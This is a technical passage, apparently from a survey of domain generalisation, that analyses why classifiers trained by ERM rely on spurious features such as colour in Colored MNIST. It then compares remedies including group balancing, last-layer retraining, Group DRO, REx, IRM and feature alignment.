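Let $S$ be the class that a digit's shape indicates: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the rest. Shape and colour conflict when, for example, $S=0$ and $C=1$, which in the original colours is a red 3. Given this shape, the label is 1 with probability 0.25, and the colour then matches it with probability $1-p$. The label is 0 with probability 0.75, and the colour then differs from it with probability $p$. By Bayes' rule,

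$$P(Y=1\mid S=0,\,C=1)=\frac{0.25\,(1-p)}{0.25\,(1-p)+0.75\,p}=\frac{1-p}{1+2p}$$

If instead both features indicate class 1, the two noise rates work in the same direction:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=1,\,C=1)=\frac{0.75\,(1-p)}{0.75\,(1-p)+0.25\,p}=\frac{3(1-p)}{3-2p}$$

When the two training domains are equally large, pooling them is the same as having one domain with the average flip rate, 0.15.

| Data | $p$ | Images where shape and colour conflict | $P(Y=1)$ if $S=0$, $C=1$ | $P(Y=1)$ if $S=1$, $C=1$ |
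|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.1 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Training domain | 0.2 | 35% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Both, pooled | 0.15 | 32.5% | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Test domain | 0.9 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Ahuja and colleagues calculate the reverse of the first case, $S=1$ and $C=0$, and get 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96 for the three domains, which agrees with the table.

When shape and colour indicate different classes, the better guess is the class indicated by colour. For example, a red 3 in the pooled training data has label 1 with probability 0.65. When shape and colour agree, the best guess is the class they share. The most accurate rule therefore uses colour alone. It is right for 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images.

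Shape still affects the probability that the label matches the colour, which in the training data is 0.94 when shape and colour agree and 0.65 when they do not. A network trained by ERM may therefore learn to recognise the digits quite well without this showing in its accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives some evidence of this. After a few passes through the data, a network reached about 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test, while its accuracy on an extra set of greyscale digits improved.

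The last row of the table also affects how to read a score. In the test domain, an image with both the shape and the colour of class 1 belongs to class 0 three times out of four. Someone who knew the test domain could therefore ignore shape, predict the opposite of the colour, and be right 90% of the time. The 75% ceiling applies only to rules that have to work everywhere, since no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 75% in all three domains at once.

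A test score clearly above 75% is therefore a warning sign. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that models that are more accurate in testing than in training have usually learned a degenerate rule such as "not colour". A model that gives every image the same label scores about 50%, which is far better than ERM in the test domain, so beating ERM does not show that a method has learned anything about shape.

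### Why more data do not help

The probability of 0.65 is a property of the pooled distribution, so more images from the same two domains only make the estimate of it more precise. Ahuja and colleagues ran their sample-size experiment on Colored MNIST as well as on their covariate-shift version of the digits, mentioned earlier. The table gives ERM's test error on both.

| Training images | Test error, Colored MNIST | Test error, exact labels and selection |
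|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 70% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 72% | 8% |

Colour and label are equally strongly linked in the two datasets, and the link reverses at test time in both. Training on sixty times as much data removes most of the error when the labels are exact, but barely reduces it on Colored MNIST.

Their Proposition 17 proves a related result for linear regression. Let

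$$Y=\gamma^\top Z_1+\varepsilon$$

where $Z_1$ contains the invariant features and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero, independent of $Z_1$. The input $X$ is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and some other features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise. It is possible to recover $Z_1$ from $X$, so the desired predictor, $\gamma^\top Z_1$, is within reach of a linear model. For each training domain $e$, let $\pi_e$ be its share of the data and let $\rho_e=\mathbb{E}_e[\varepsilon X]$.

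According to the proposition, if $\rho_e$ is not zero in every training domain, linear ERM with squared loss does not learn the desired predictor even with unlimited data, except for a measure-zero set of shares $\pi_e$. Shares drawn at random would almost never fall in that set.

The proof is short. The error of the desired predictor is exactly $\varepsilon$, so at that predictor the gradient of the pooled loss is proportional to

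$$\sum_e \pi_e\,\rho_e$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the correlations between noise and input would have to cancel across domains. This happens only if the shares have exactly the right values. The proof is for linear predictors, although the paper's summary also applies the result to polynomial models.

The same gradient argument applies to the coloured digits if we code label, shape and colour as ±1 and fit a linear regression. With unlimited pooled data, the weights are 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour, so the prediction follows colour whenever the two conflict. The weight on colour is zero only if the average flip rate is 0.5.

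Dependence on colour can raise squared loss without lowering accuracy. By the formulas above, the best guess follows shape whenever the average flip rate is between 0.25 and 0.75, even though the probabilities still depend on colour. ERM would therefore switch to shape if more than about 13% of the pooled images came from the domain with a flip rate of 0.9, which would push the average above 0.25. For the same reason, Colored MNIST is a hard test for ERM only when the reversed domain is held out, which matters for benchmarks that hold out each domain in turn.

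### What ERM scores in practice

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on Colored MNIST, with ten runs for each method. They also trained a network on greyscale copies of the images, so it could not use colour. The table compares the mean accuracies with the theoretical scores of four simple rules.

| Rule or model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |
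| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Opposite of colour | 15% | 90% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| ERM, measured | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on greyscale images, measured | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM result is easy to reproduce. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) ran ERM separately in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* and report 17.2% accuracy in the worst domain.

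The greyscale network's test accuracy is two points below the ceiling. If a model puts a fraction $m$ of the digits in the wrong group, its expected accuracy is $0.75-0.5m$, because a misclassified digit still counts as correct when its label was flipped. Two points therefore correspond to mistakes on about 4% of the digits. Because the label noise halves the effect of digit errors on accuracy, a small difference in accuracy near the ceiling reflects a difference in digit errors twice as large.

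ERM's scores are harder to explain because they exceed those of the pure colour rule by 2.4 points in training and 7.1 points at test. Memorisation is one possible explanation. No rule based on shape and colour can be right for more than 85% of the training distribution, and with tens of thousands of images the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so the extra 2.4 points in training must come from fitting the noise in individual images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the same 85% limit to detect memorisation, and finds that ERM fits the training sets almost perfectly if trained for long enough.

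Memorising noisy labels can also raise the test score considerably, even if the model has not learned that colour is unreliable. In an extreme case, a model memorises every training label, reaching 100% training accuracy, and gives each new image the label of a similar training image with the same shape class and colour. When a test image's shape and colour conflict, the model predicts the class of the shape 35% of the time, and that prediction is nearly always right. Its accuracy is 36% on these images and 28% on the others, or 33% overall.

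ERM's 87.4% is about a sixth of the way from 85% to 100%. The same fraction of the way from 10% to 33% is a test accuracy of roughly 14%, which would account for about half of the gap at test. This estimate is crude because the two scores may not rise in proportion.

Something else probably contributes, because the network in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* already had about 15% accuracy in the test domain when its training accuracy was 85%. Small departures from the colour rule may be enough to explain this. Suppose a network follows shape in 8% of the images where shape and colour conflict. On new images from the training domains, this lowers its accuracy by less than one point, because conflicts are fairly rare there and colour is only slightly more reliable than shape when they occur. In the test domain, conflicts are twice as common and shape is right in 96%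 of them, so following shape equally often raises accuracy by about five points.

Memorisation thus explains all of the excess in training but perhaps only part of the excess at test. The greyscale network, however, shows no sign of having memorised noise, since its training accuracy is below 75%, and it is unclear why the two networks differ in this respect.

ERM's test score on Colored MNIST depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it is regularised. Ahuja and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data and got a test accuracy of 28% with 60,000 images. This is much closer to the pure memoriser's 33% than Arjovsky and colleagues' 17% is, so the 11-point gain does not show better generalisation.

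### Does the label noise rig the test?

One could object that colour is the better feature only because a quarter of the labels are wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that colour is more strongly correlated with the label "by construction", so any algorithm that only minimises training error will tend to use it.

The objection is right about how much depends on the noise. Let the noise rate be $\eta$ instead of 0.25. The best pooled guess for an image with conflicting features then follows colour exactly when

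$$\eta>\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average flip rate in training. With the usual training domains, any noise rate above 15% would do. At 10% the best rule would follow shape and score 90% in every domain, and a perfect learner would pass the test without any special method.

Label noise gives a perfect learner a reason to prefer colour only if colour also contains information about which labels are flipped, as it does when step 3 starts from the noisy label. Colored MNIST is therefore a poor model of careless annotation. If people mislabel some photographs of cows at random, the grass in those photographs does not change to match the mistake. Such errors lower every model's accuracy, but they give a perfect learner no reason to prefer the background.

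A better real counterpart is a label that the image does not fully determine. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy. The visible signs of a tumour might predict the biopsy result only 75% of the time. If a hospital also sent most patients with confirmed tumours to one scanner, traces of that scanner in the image would depend on the true result, even when the visible signs were misleading. A model trained with ERM could use these traces to predict better within that hospital, but it should not rely on them elsewhere.

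Ahuja and colleagues mention a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays by relying on the source of the data instead of the state of the lungs. These models used a spurious feature on real data, but that alone does not show that the state of the lungs predicted the label less well than the source did, as the analogy with Colored MNIST requires.

Photographs that people label by looking at them are different. The same dialogue points out that annotation projects often use several people per image to make the label close to a fixed function of the pixels. If domains share a labelling process, $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding, though it may need data from many domains. One of the two characters cites an opposing view from Bernhard Schölkopf, who treats digit recognition as predicting a cause from its effect, because the pixels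 result from the digit the writer had in mind. On that view, $P(Y\mid X)$ often varies between domains. The disagreement is partly about whether the label is the writer's intention or the annotator's judgement.

Ahuja and colleagues use the annotation argument to explain why ERM did so well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. Many of the datasets in that comparison are images labelled by people, and are perhaps closer to covariate shift than to Colored MNIST.

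Colored MNIST is therefore good evidence about minimising average loss itself. A better optimiser or a larger sample would not make ERM ignore colour, and a method that does ignore it reaches only 75% training accuracy when 85% is available. The dataset is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice, because its designers chose the noise rate. In a photographic dataset with 2% label noise, the background would have to match the label more than 98% of the time to predict it better than the object does. If ERM relies on a background that matches less often than that, the cause must lie in the network, its training or the limited data.

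## Why networks use a spurious feature even when the true one would suffice

When shape determines the label exactly, a classifier can be perfectly accurate without using colour, but networks trained by ERM often use it anyway. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues made the task as easy as they could and examined what still went wrong.

### An easy task

They set five conditions, each of which excludes a simpler explanation for failure:

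- The invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, so the spurious feature adds no information.
- The invariant feature has the same distribution in every domain. Otherwise the test domain could contain, say, half-hidden cows that are harder than any in training.
- The two features are independent given the label, so the background says nothing about the shape of a particular cow.
- The spurious feature is a single number with two possible values in training. Many weak spurious features could otherwise add up to a strong one.
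- The two features occupy separate coordinates of the input, so a model can use one without the other.

The simplest such task has two inputs, a shape score $x_{\text{inv}}$ and a background $x_{\text{sp}}$. The label $y$ is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The shape score always equals $y$, while the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand and equals $y$ with probability $p$.

With long training, a linear classifier approaches the widest-margin boundary, which is defined by the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side with a score of at least 1. Here those weights are 1 on shape and 0 on background for any $p$ below 1. The example therefore does not reproduce the problem, and Nagarajan and colleagues identify two things it leaves out.

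### Geometric skew

Some cows are harder to recognise than others. Let the shape score be 5 for a clear cow and 1 for a hard one, with −5 and −1 for camels, and let the background be ±2. Suppose 1% of animals are hard. A thousand cows on grass will include about ten hard ones, but twenty cows on sand have an 82% chance of including none. The same is true of a thousand camels on sand and twenty on grass. Assume that neither small group contains a hard animal.

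A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1 to give the hard cows a score of 1. Weights of 1/3 on shape and 1/3 on background are cheaper, with a norm of 0.47 instead of 1, and they also work:

| Animal | Score from shape | Score from background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cow on grass (training) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Clear cow on sand (training) | 5/3 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Hard cow on sand (test only) | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |

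This is the maximum-margin classifier, and it labels the last cow a camel. Adding one hard cow on sand and one hard camel on grass to the training set would restore the weights to 1 and 0.

The general argument is that a model can use the background to classify the majority of examples and then needs the invariant feature only for the minority of exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, that classifying a training set by its invariant features takes a larger norm as the set grows. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. The geometric skew is the resulting gap between the norm needed for the minority and the norm needed for the whole set.

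Let $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest invariant-only weights that fit the minority and the whole set, let $r=\lVert w_{\min}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, and let the spurious feature be $\pm B$. If the skew is large enough, their proof gives

$$1-2\sqrt{r^2+\frac{1}{4B^2\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2}}\;\le\;B\,w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2, so the bounds are 0.36 and 4, and the true value is 0.67. The bounds are loose, but they show that the classifier must use the background when the minority is easy to fit, and that it stops doing so as $r$ approaches 1.

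A maximum-margin classifier isolates this skew because duplicate examples and longer training do not change the classifier. On digits represented by 50,000 random features, as the link between the spurious feature and the label rose from 50% to 100% in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data where that link was fully reversed.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a dataset about obesity. It made no test errors and put almost no weight on whether a person used public transport. They then trained a new classifier on 581 people for whom transport use matched the label and 10 for whom it did not. This classifier was right for 99.5% of test cases where transport use matched the label, but only 57.2% of those where it did not.

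### Statistical skew

The other problem appears even with the original four points at ±1, because training stops after a finite time. With the loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, very small steps and weights that start at zero, the weights at time $t$ satisfy

$$w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{sp}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

| Training time | Shape weight, $p=0.9$ | Background weight, $p=0.9$ | Ratio of background to shape, $p=0.9$ | Same ratio, $p=0.6$ |
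|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At the start every example has the same loss, so the first steps follow each feature's average correlation with the label, which is $2p-1=0.8$ for the background and 1 for shape. Later the gradients shrink along with the losses. The background weight never falls, and the shape weight outgrows it so slowly that halving the ratio of background weight to shape weight requires roughly squaring the training time.

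A reversed background causes no errors here because the shape weight is always larger than the background weight. It would cause errors for animals with a weaker shape score, or if the background signal were stronger at test time than in training. At time 100, the background signal would have to be about four times as strong as in training to cause errors.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digits, one with each value of a spurious extra channel. These 60,000 images formed a control set with neither skew. The researchers then duplicated the images in which the channel matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Duplicating images does not move a maximum-margin boundary, so any added dependence on the channel must come from the statistical skew. A fully connected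 network trained on the duplicated set was less robust than one trained on the control set to changes in the channel's brightness and in its correlation with the label.

A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line drawn through them. But it was not completely robust even after training on the control set, so the two skews may not fully explain why deep networks use spurious features.

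### Altered photographs

Both skews affect ordinary network training at once. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, half of each class's training images contained a line in a colour unique to that class. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the link between colour and class changed at test time.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to distinguish cats from dogs using 18,000 photographs, nearly all tinted blue and about 20 tinted green, without regard to species. Its accuracy dropped by at least 20 points on an all-green test set, though the drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green. Colour had no link with the label, but subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a copy of a blue photograph and a negative of a green one. Patterns in that difference therefore predict the species for all but about 20 training images, so the network can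 rely on them as it can rely on grass to recognise cows. This is a covariate shift towards a region with very few training examples, so the geometric argument also applies when there is no visible correlation.

### Large models and small groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the model. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are very rare. They weighted the loss so that each group (a combination of hair colour and gender) counted equally, and measured the error on the worst group. Worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image, although average error improved with size. On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, the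 best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training image. When the loss was not weighted by group, worst-group error was poor at every size.

In their explanation, training favours whichever feature leaves the model with less to memorise. A model that fits every training example can use the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions, or use the core (invariant) feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Their synthetic data has 3,000 examples, of which 10% are exceptions, and its noise level means the core features alone can classify about 84% correctly. The model would therefore have to memorise about 300 examples if it used the spurious feature and about 480 if it used the core features. With groups of equal size, using the spurious feature would require memorising 1,500, and in that setting large models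 had the lowest worst-group error.

This count of mistakes to memorise depends on noise in the core feature. If the core feature were perfect, a network using it would have nothing to memorise, so by this argument it should succeed. Geometric skew covers that case because it depends on the weights needed to fit each group, not on the number of mistakes.

### The preference for simple features

A different explanation is that networks prefer whichever feature is simpler. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half alone was enough to determine the label. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. However, the digit matched the label in every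 training example, so nothing in the training set showed that it was the wrong feature to use.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) repeated the experiment while varying how often the digit matched the label in the training images. When they always matched, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. When they matched in 99% or 95% of images, a linear classifier trained on the network's internal features could recover the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. The preference thus affects which features a network uses to predict more than which features it represents.

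Why would a simple feature win? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for the spurious feature to be the faster one to learn early in training:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The four-point example follows the same rule. Its first steps increase the background weight by $B(2p-1)$ and the shape weight by 1, so with $p=0.9$ and a background of strength $B=2$, the background weight initially grows 1.6 times as fast as the shape weight.

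A feature that a network learns early can keep its advantage for a long time. Once that feature classifies most examples correctly, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the network responds less to other features. This effect is called gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why networks trained on textures learn a few coarse patterns instead of many fine ones that predict the label better.

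*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data whose true signal is whether two binary inputs differ. Without a spurious feature, the network can learn this signal from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension. That number is no longer enough when a spurious feature also predicts the label linearly.

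*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that more data can still overcome the preference. It treats learning as compression, which minimises the total bits needed to describe a rule and correct its errors. Suppose the true rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. The shortcut needs 0.29 bits of correction per example, so the true rule requires fewer bits in total after about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 124,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

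Simplicity is not necessary for failure, though. In the obesity data the true rule was itself linear, and the classifier still used public transport.

### Balancing the groups and regularising

The two skews call for different remedies. Duplicating or upweighting the exceptions removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one, because it adds no new points to the training set. An L2 penalty speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin boundary, but this does not help if that boundary uses the background. Removing majority examples reduces both skews, because the groups are then similarly likely to contain hard cases.

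The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit these predictions. Upweighting failed in large models, but a large network trained on a balanced subset of only 3.4% of the CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with weights. Both had an average error of about 11%. A stronger L2 penalty also lowered worst-group error in large weighted models but raised average error, presumably because it restored some of the effect of the weights, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

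*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regularised linear regression, some dependence on the spurious feature can lower the loss on data from the training distribution. Tuning the penalty on such data may therefore select a model that uses the spurious feature.

### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents the true feature, changing the weights on its features should be enough to make it rely on that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network by ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are correlated with the label "contradiction".

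| Dataset | ERM | ERM on a balanced subset | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 68.9% | 74.7% |

Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

In another experiment, a network trained on Waterbirds images in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. This rose to 94% when the test birds stood on plain grey, which suggests that the network could recognise the birds but relied on the backgrounds when they were present. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so it may have already learned features useful for recognising birds. The digit-and-vehicle networks had no such pretraining.

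*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that last-layer retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, although previous work had reported gains in that setting. The variants that appeared to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Retraining therefore takes little compute, but it still depends on balancing the groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, retraining could raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious features.

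### Larger learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that large learning rates can reduce reliance on spurious features without group labels in training. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which shape determines the label and colour disagrees with it in only 2.5% of training images, while colour and label are independent at test. Across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25, the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, and larger rates generally did better. A fully connected network gained much less, from 72.7% to 76.1%. On CelebA, a transformer's worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.2%, still far below what balancing achieves.

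They attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make a network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on colour. With two classes, if the predicted class scores $k$ higher than the other, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{k})$ on an image where colour misleads the network and $\ln(1+e^{-k})$ on the rest. If 2.5% of images are such exceptions, they account for about 10% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 95% at $k=5$. The exceptions then dominate the gradient, as if someone had upweighted them. In support of this, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training.

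The learning rate is not the only setting with this effect. In a separate comparison on the same digits, tuning the learning rate gave 92.2% accuracy, momentum 91.2% and an L2 penalty 89.7%, while a high learning rate combined with an L2 penalty reached 94.3%. These are the best scores on test data in which the link between digit and colour is broken, and validation images that keep the training link might favour a different setting.

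## What the main training methods assume about the shift

Balancing the groups requires identifying which training examples are the exceptions. Most methods designed for domain generalisation need only a domain label for each example. They replace ERM's average loss with an objective that compares the domains, and the choice of what to compare implies an assumption about how a new domain will differ from the training domains.

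Colored MNIST is a quick test of that assumption. One rule predicts the class indicated by colour, and another predicts the class indicated by shape. Under 0-1 loss, a rule's risk is its error rate, so the colour rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains, and the shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both. A method passes the test only if its objective favours the shape rule, even though that rule has the higher risk in each training domain.

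### Worst-case training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the risk in the worst training domain:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(f)$$

The worst risk is 0.2 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so Group DRO chooses colour.

Reweighting the domains would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the solution to worst-case training is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, so worst-case training amounts to ERM with particular weights on the domains. Any such weighting gives colour an average flip rate between 0.1 and 0.2, and shape predicts the label better only when that rate is above 0.25. With cross-entropy loss, worst-case training puts all the weight on the domain with a flip rate of 0.2. When colour and shape conflict, the best predictor for that domain still gives the class indicated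 by colour a probability of 0.57.

Group DRO assumes that a new domain will be a mixture of the training domains. This assumption can be useful under covariate shift. Suppose again that $y=x^2$ and the model is a straight line. One domain has inputs on $[0,1]$ and supplies 90% of the data, and the other has inputs on $[1,2]$. ERM's mean squared error is 0.039 in the first domain and 0.285 in the second. Group DRO returns the line $2x-\tfrac23$, which has an error of 0.089 in both.

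### Extrapolating from the training risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* extends the worst case beyond mixtures. Its first method, MM-REx, minimises

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is Group DRO. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ allows negative weights on the easier domains, so the hardest domain can have a weight above 1. If $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, colour's value is $2\times0.2-0.1=0.3$, while shape's is still 0.25. Shape has the lower value whenever $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5.

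On Colored MNIST these weights correspond to actual domains. Weights of 2 and −1 on flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 describe a domain with a flip rate of 0.3, and $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ reaches the test domain's 0.9. The method assumes that new domains differ from the training domains in the same direction as the training domains differ from each other, but perhaps by much more. Extrapolation can also produce impossible domains. If the larger weight is on the domain with the lower flip rate, the resulting flip rate is negative once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −1.

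The second method, V-REx, is simpler and adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big)$$

The sum of the risks plus the weighted penalty is $0.3+0.0025\beta$ for colour and 0.5 for shape, so shape has the lower total once $\beta$ exceeds 80. If the code averages the risks instead of summing them, the threshold is 40.

A network can also mix the rules, following colour on a random fraction $q$ of images and shape on the rest. The V-REx objective is then $0.5-0.2q+0.0025\beta q^2$, which is lowest at $q=40/\beta$. The best mix therefore follows colour on half of the images at $\beta=80$ and on 0.4% of them at $\beta=10{,}000$. Actual training uses cross-entropy, so these values are not a guide to setting $\beta$, but they show why it may have to be very large.

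V-REx assumes that a model using only stable features has the same risk in every domain. This assumption fails if $Y$ is noisier in some domains than in others. In the example with three scalar variables, $X_1$ causes $Y$ with noise of variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives risks of 10 and 20, while using $X_2$ as the prediction gives a risk of 1 in both domains, so V-REx selects the spurious variable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx performs poorly on tasks of this kind and well when the varying noise is in $X_2$ instead. The paper also proves that, for linear models with constant noise in $Y$, equal risks are enough to identify the causes of $Y$ if the domains include three different interventions on each input variable.

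### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM compares the domains' best classifiers, not their risks. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

With squared or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier for a given representation predicts the average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every domain, at least for feature values that the domains share.

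Colour fails this test because an image in the colour of class 1 has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. A representation containing both colour and shape also fails, because when the two features conflict, the label matches the colour with probability 0.75 in the first domain and 0.57 in the second. Shape alone passes, since an image with the shape of class 1 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both domains. A constant representation also passes, but its risk is higher.

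This works only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities. With 0–1 loss, colour would satisfy the constraint, because predicting the class most often paired with each colour is the best way to use colour in both domains.

Solving the constrained problem directly is hard, since each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train networks with a penalty, called IRMv1:

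$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that domain.

Suppose label and colour are coded as ±1 and the prediction is $cC$, a multiple of the colour. With loss $\tfrac12(\text{prediction}-Y)^2$, the gradients in the two domains are $c(c-0.8)$ and $c(c-0.6)$, which are both zero only if $c=0$. For shape, the gradient is $c(c-0.5)$ in both domains, so $c=0.5$ has no penalty. But the penalty on colour can be small. At $c=0.7$ it is $0.0098\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 before the shape predictor has a lower objective value than this one.

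Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared gradient by multiplying gradients from two separate batches of the same domain to avoid bias. The estimate can be negative, so a negative penalty in a training log does not necessarily indicate a bug.

### Feature alignment

A different family of methods makes the features look alike in every domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)+\beta\sum_{e<e'}D\big(P_e(\Phi(X)),\,P_{e'}(\Phi(X))\big)$$

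The methods use different distances $D$. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the features. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to identify the domain from the features, and adjusts the features to make this as hard as possible.

Alignment methods assume that the useful features have the same distribution in every domain. This is reasonable if two cameras photograph the same mix of animals but one gives its pictures a yellow tint. Alignment then removes the tint, because only the tint distinguishes the domains.

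On Colored MNIST, alignment penalises neither colour alone nor shape alone, because in every domain about half of the digits are red and about half belong to each class. It slightly penalises a representation with both features, because shape and colour agree in 70% of images in one training domain and 65% in the other. A strong penalty may therefore discourage using both features, and colour alone has a lower training risk than shape alone. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that CORAL fails on Colored MNIST and attributes the failure to CORAL ignoring the labels.

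Aligning the features within each class would reject colour, because 90% of images labelled 1 have the colour of class 1 in one training domain and 80% in the other, while 75% have the shape of class 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this approach could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. It also fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that independence within classes is the right constraint when the label affects the spurious feature. But aligning within classes fails if the mix of digits within a class changes between domains, because the shape features then change too.

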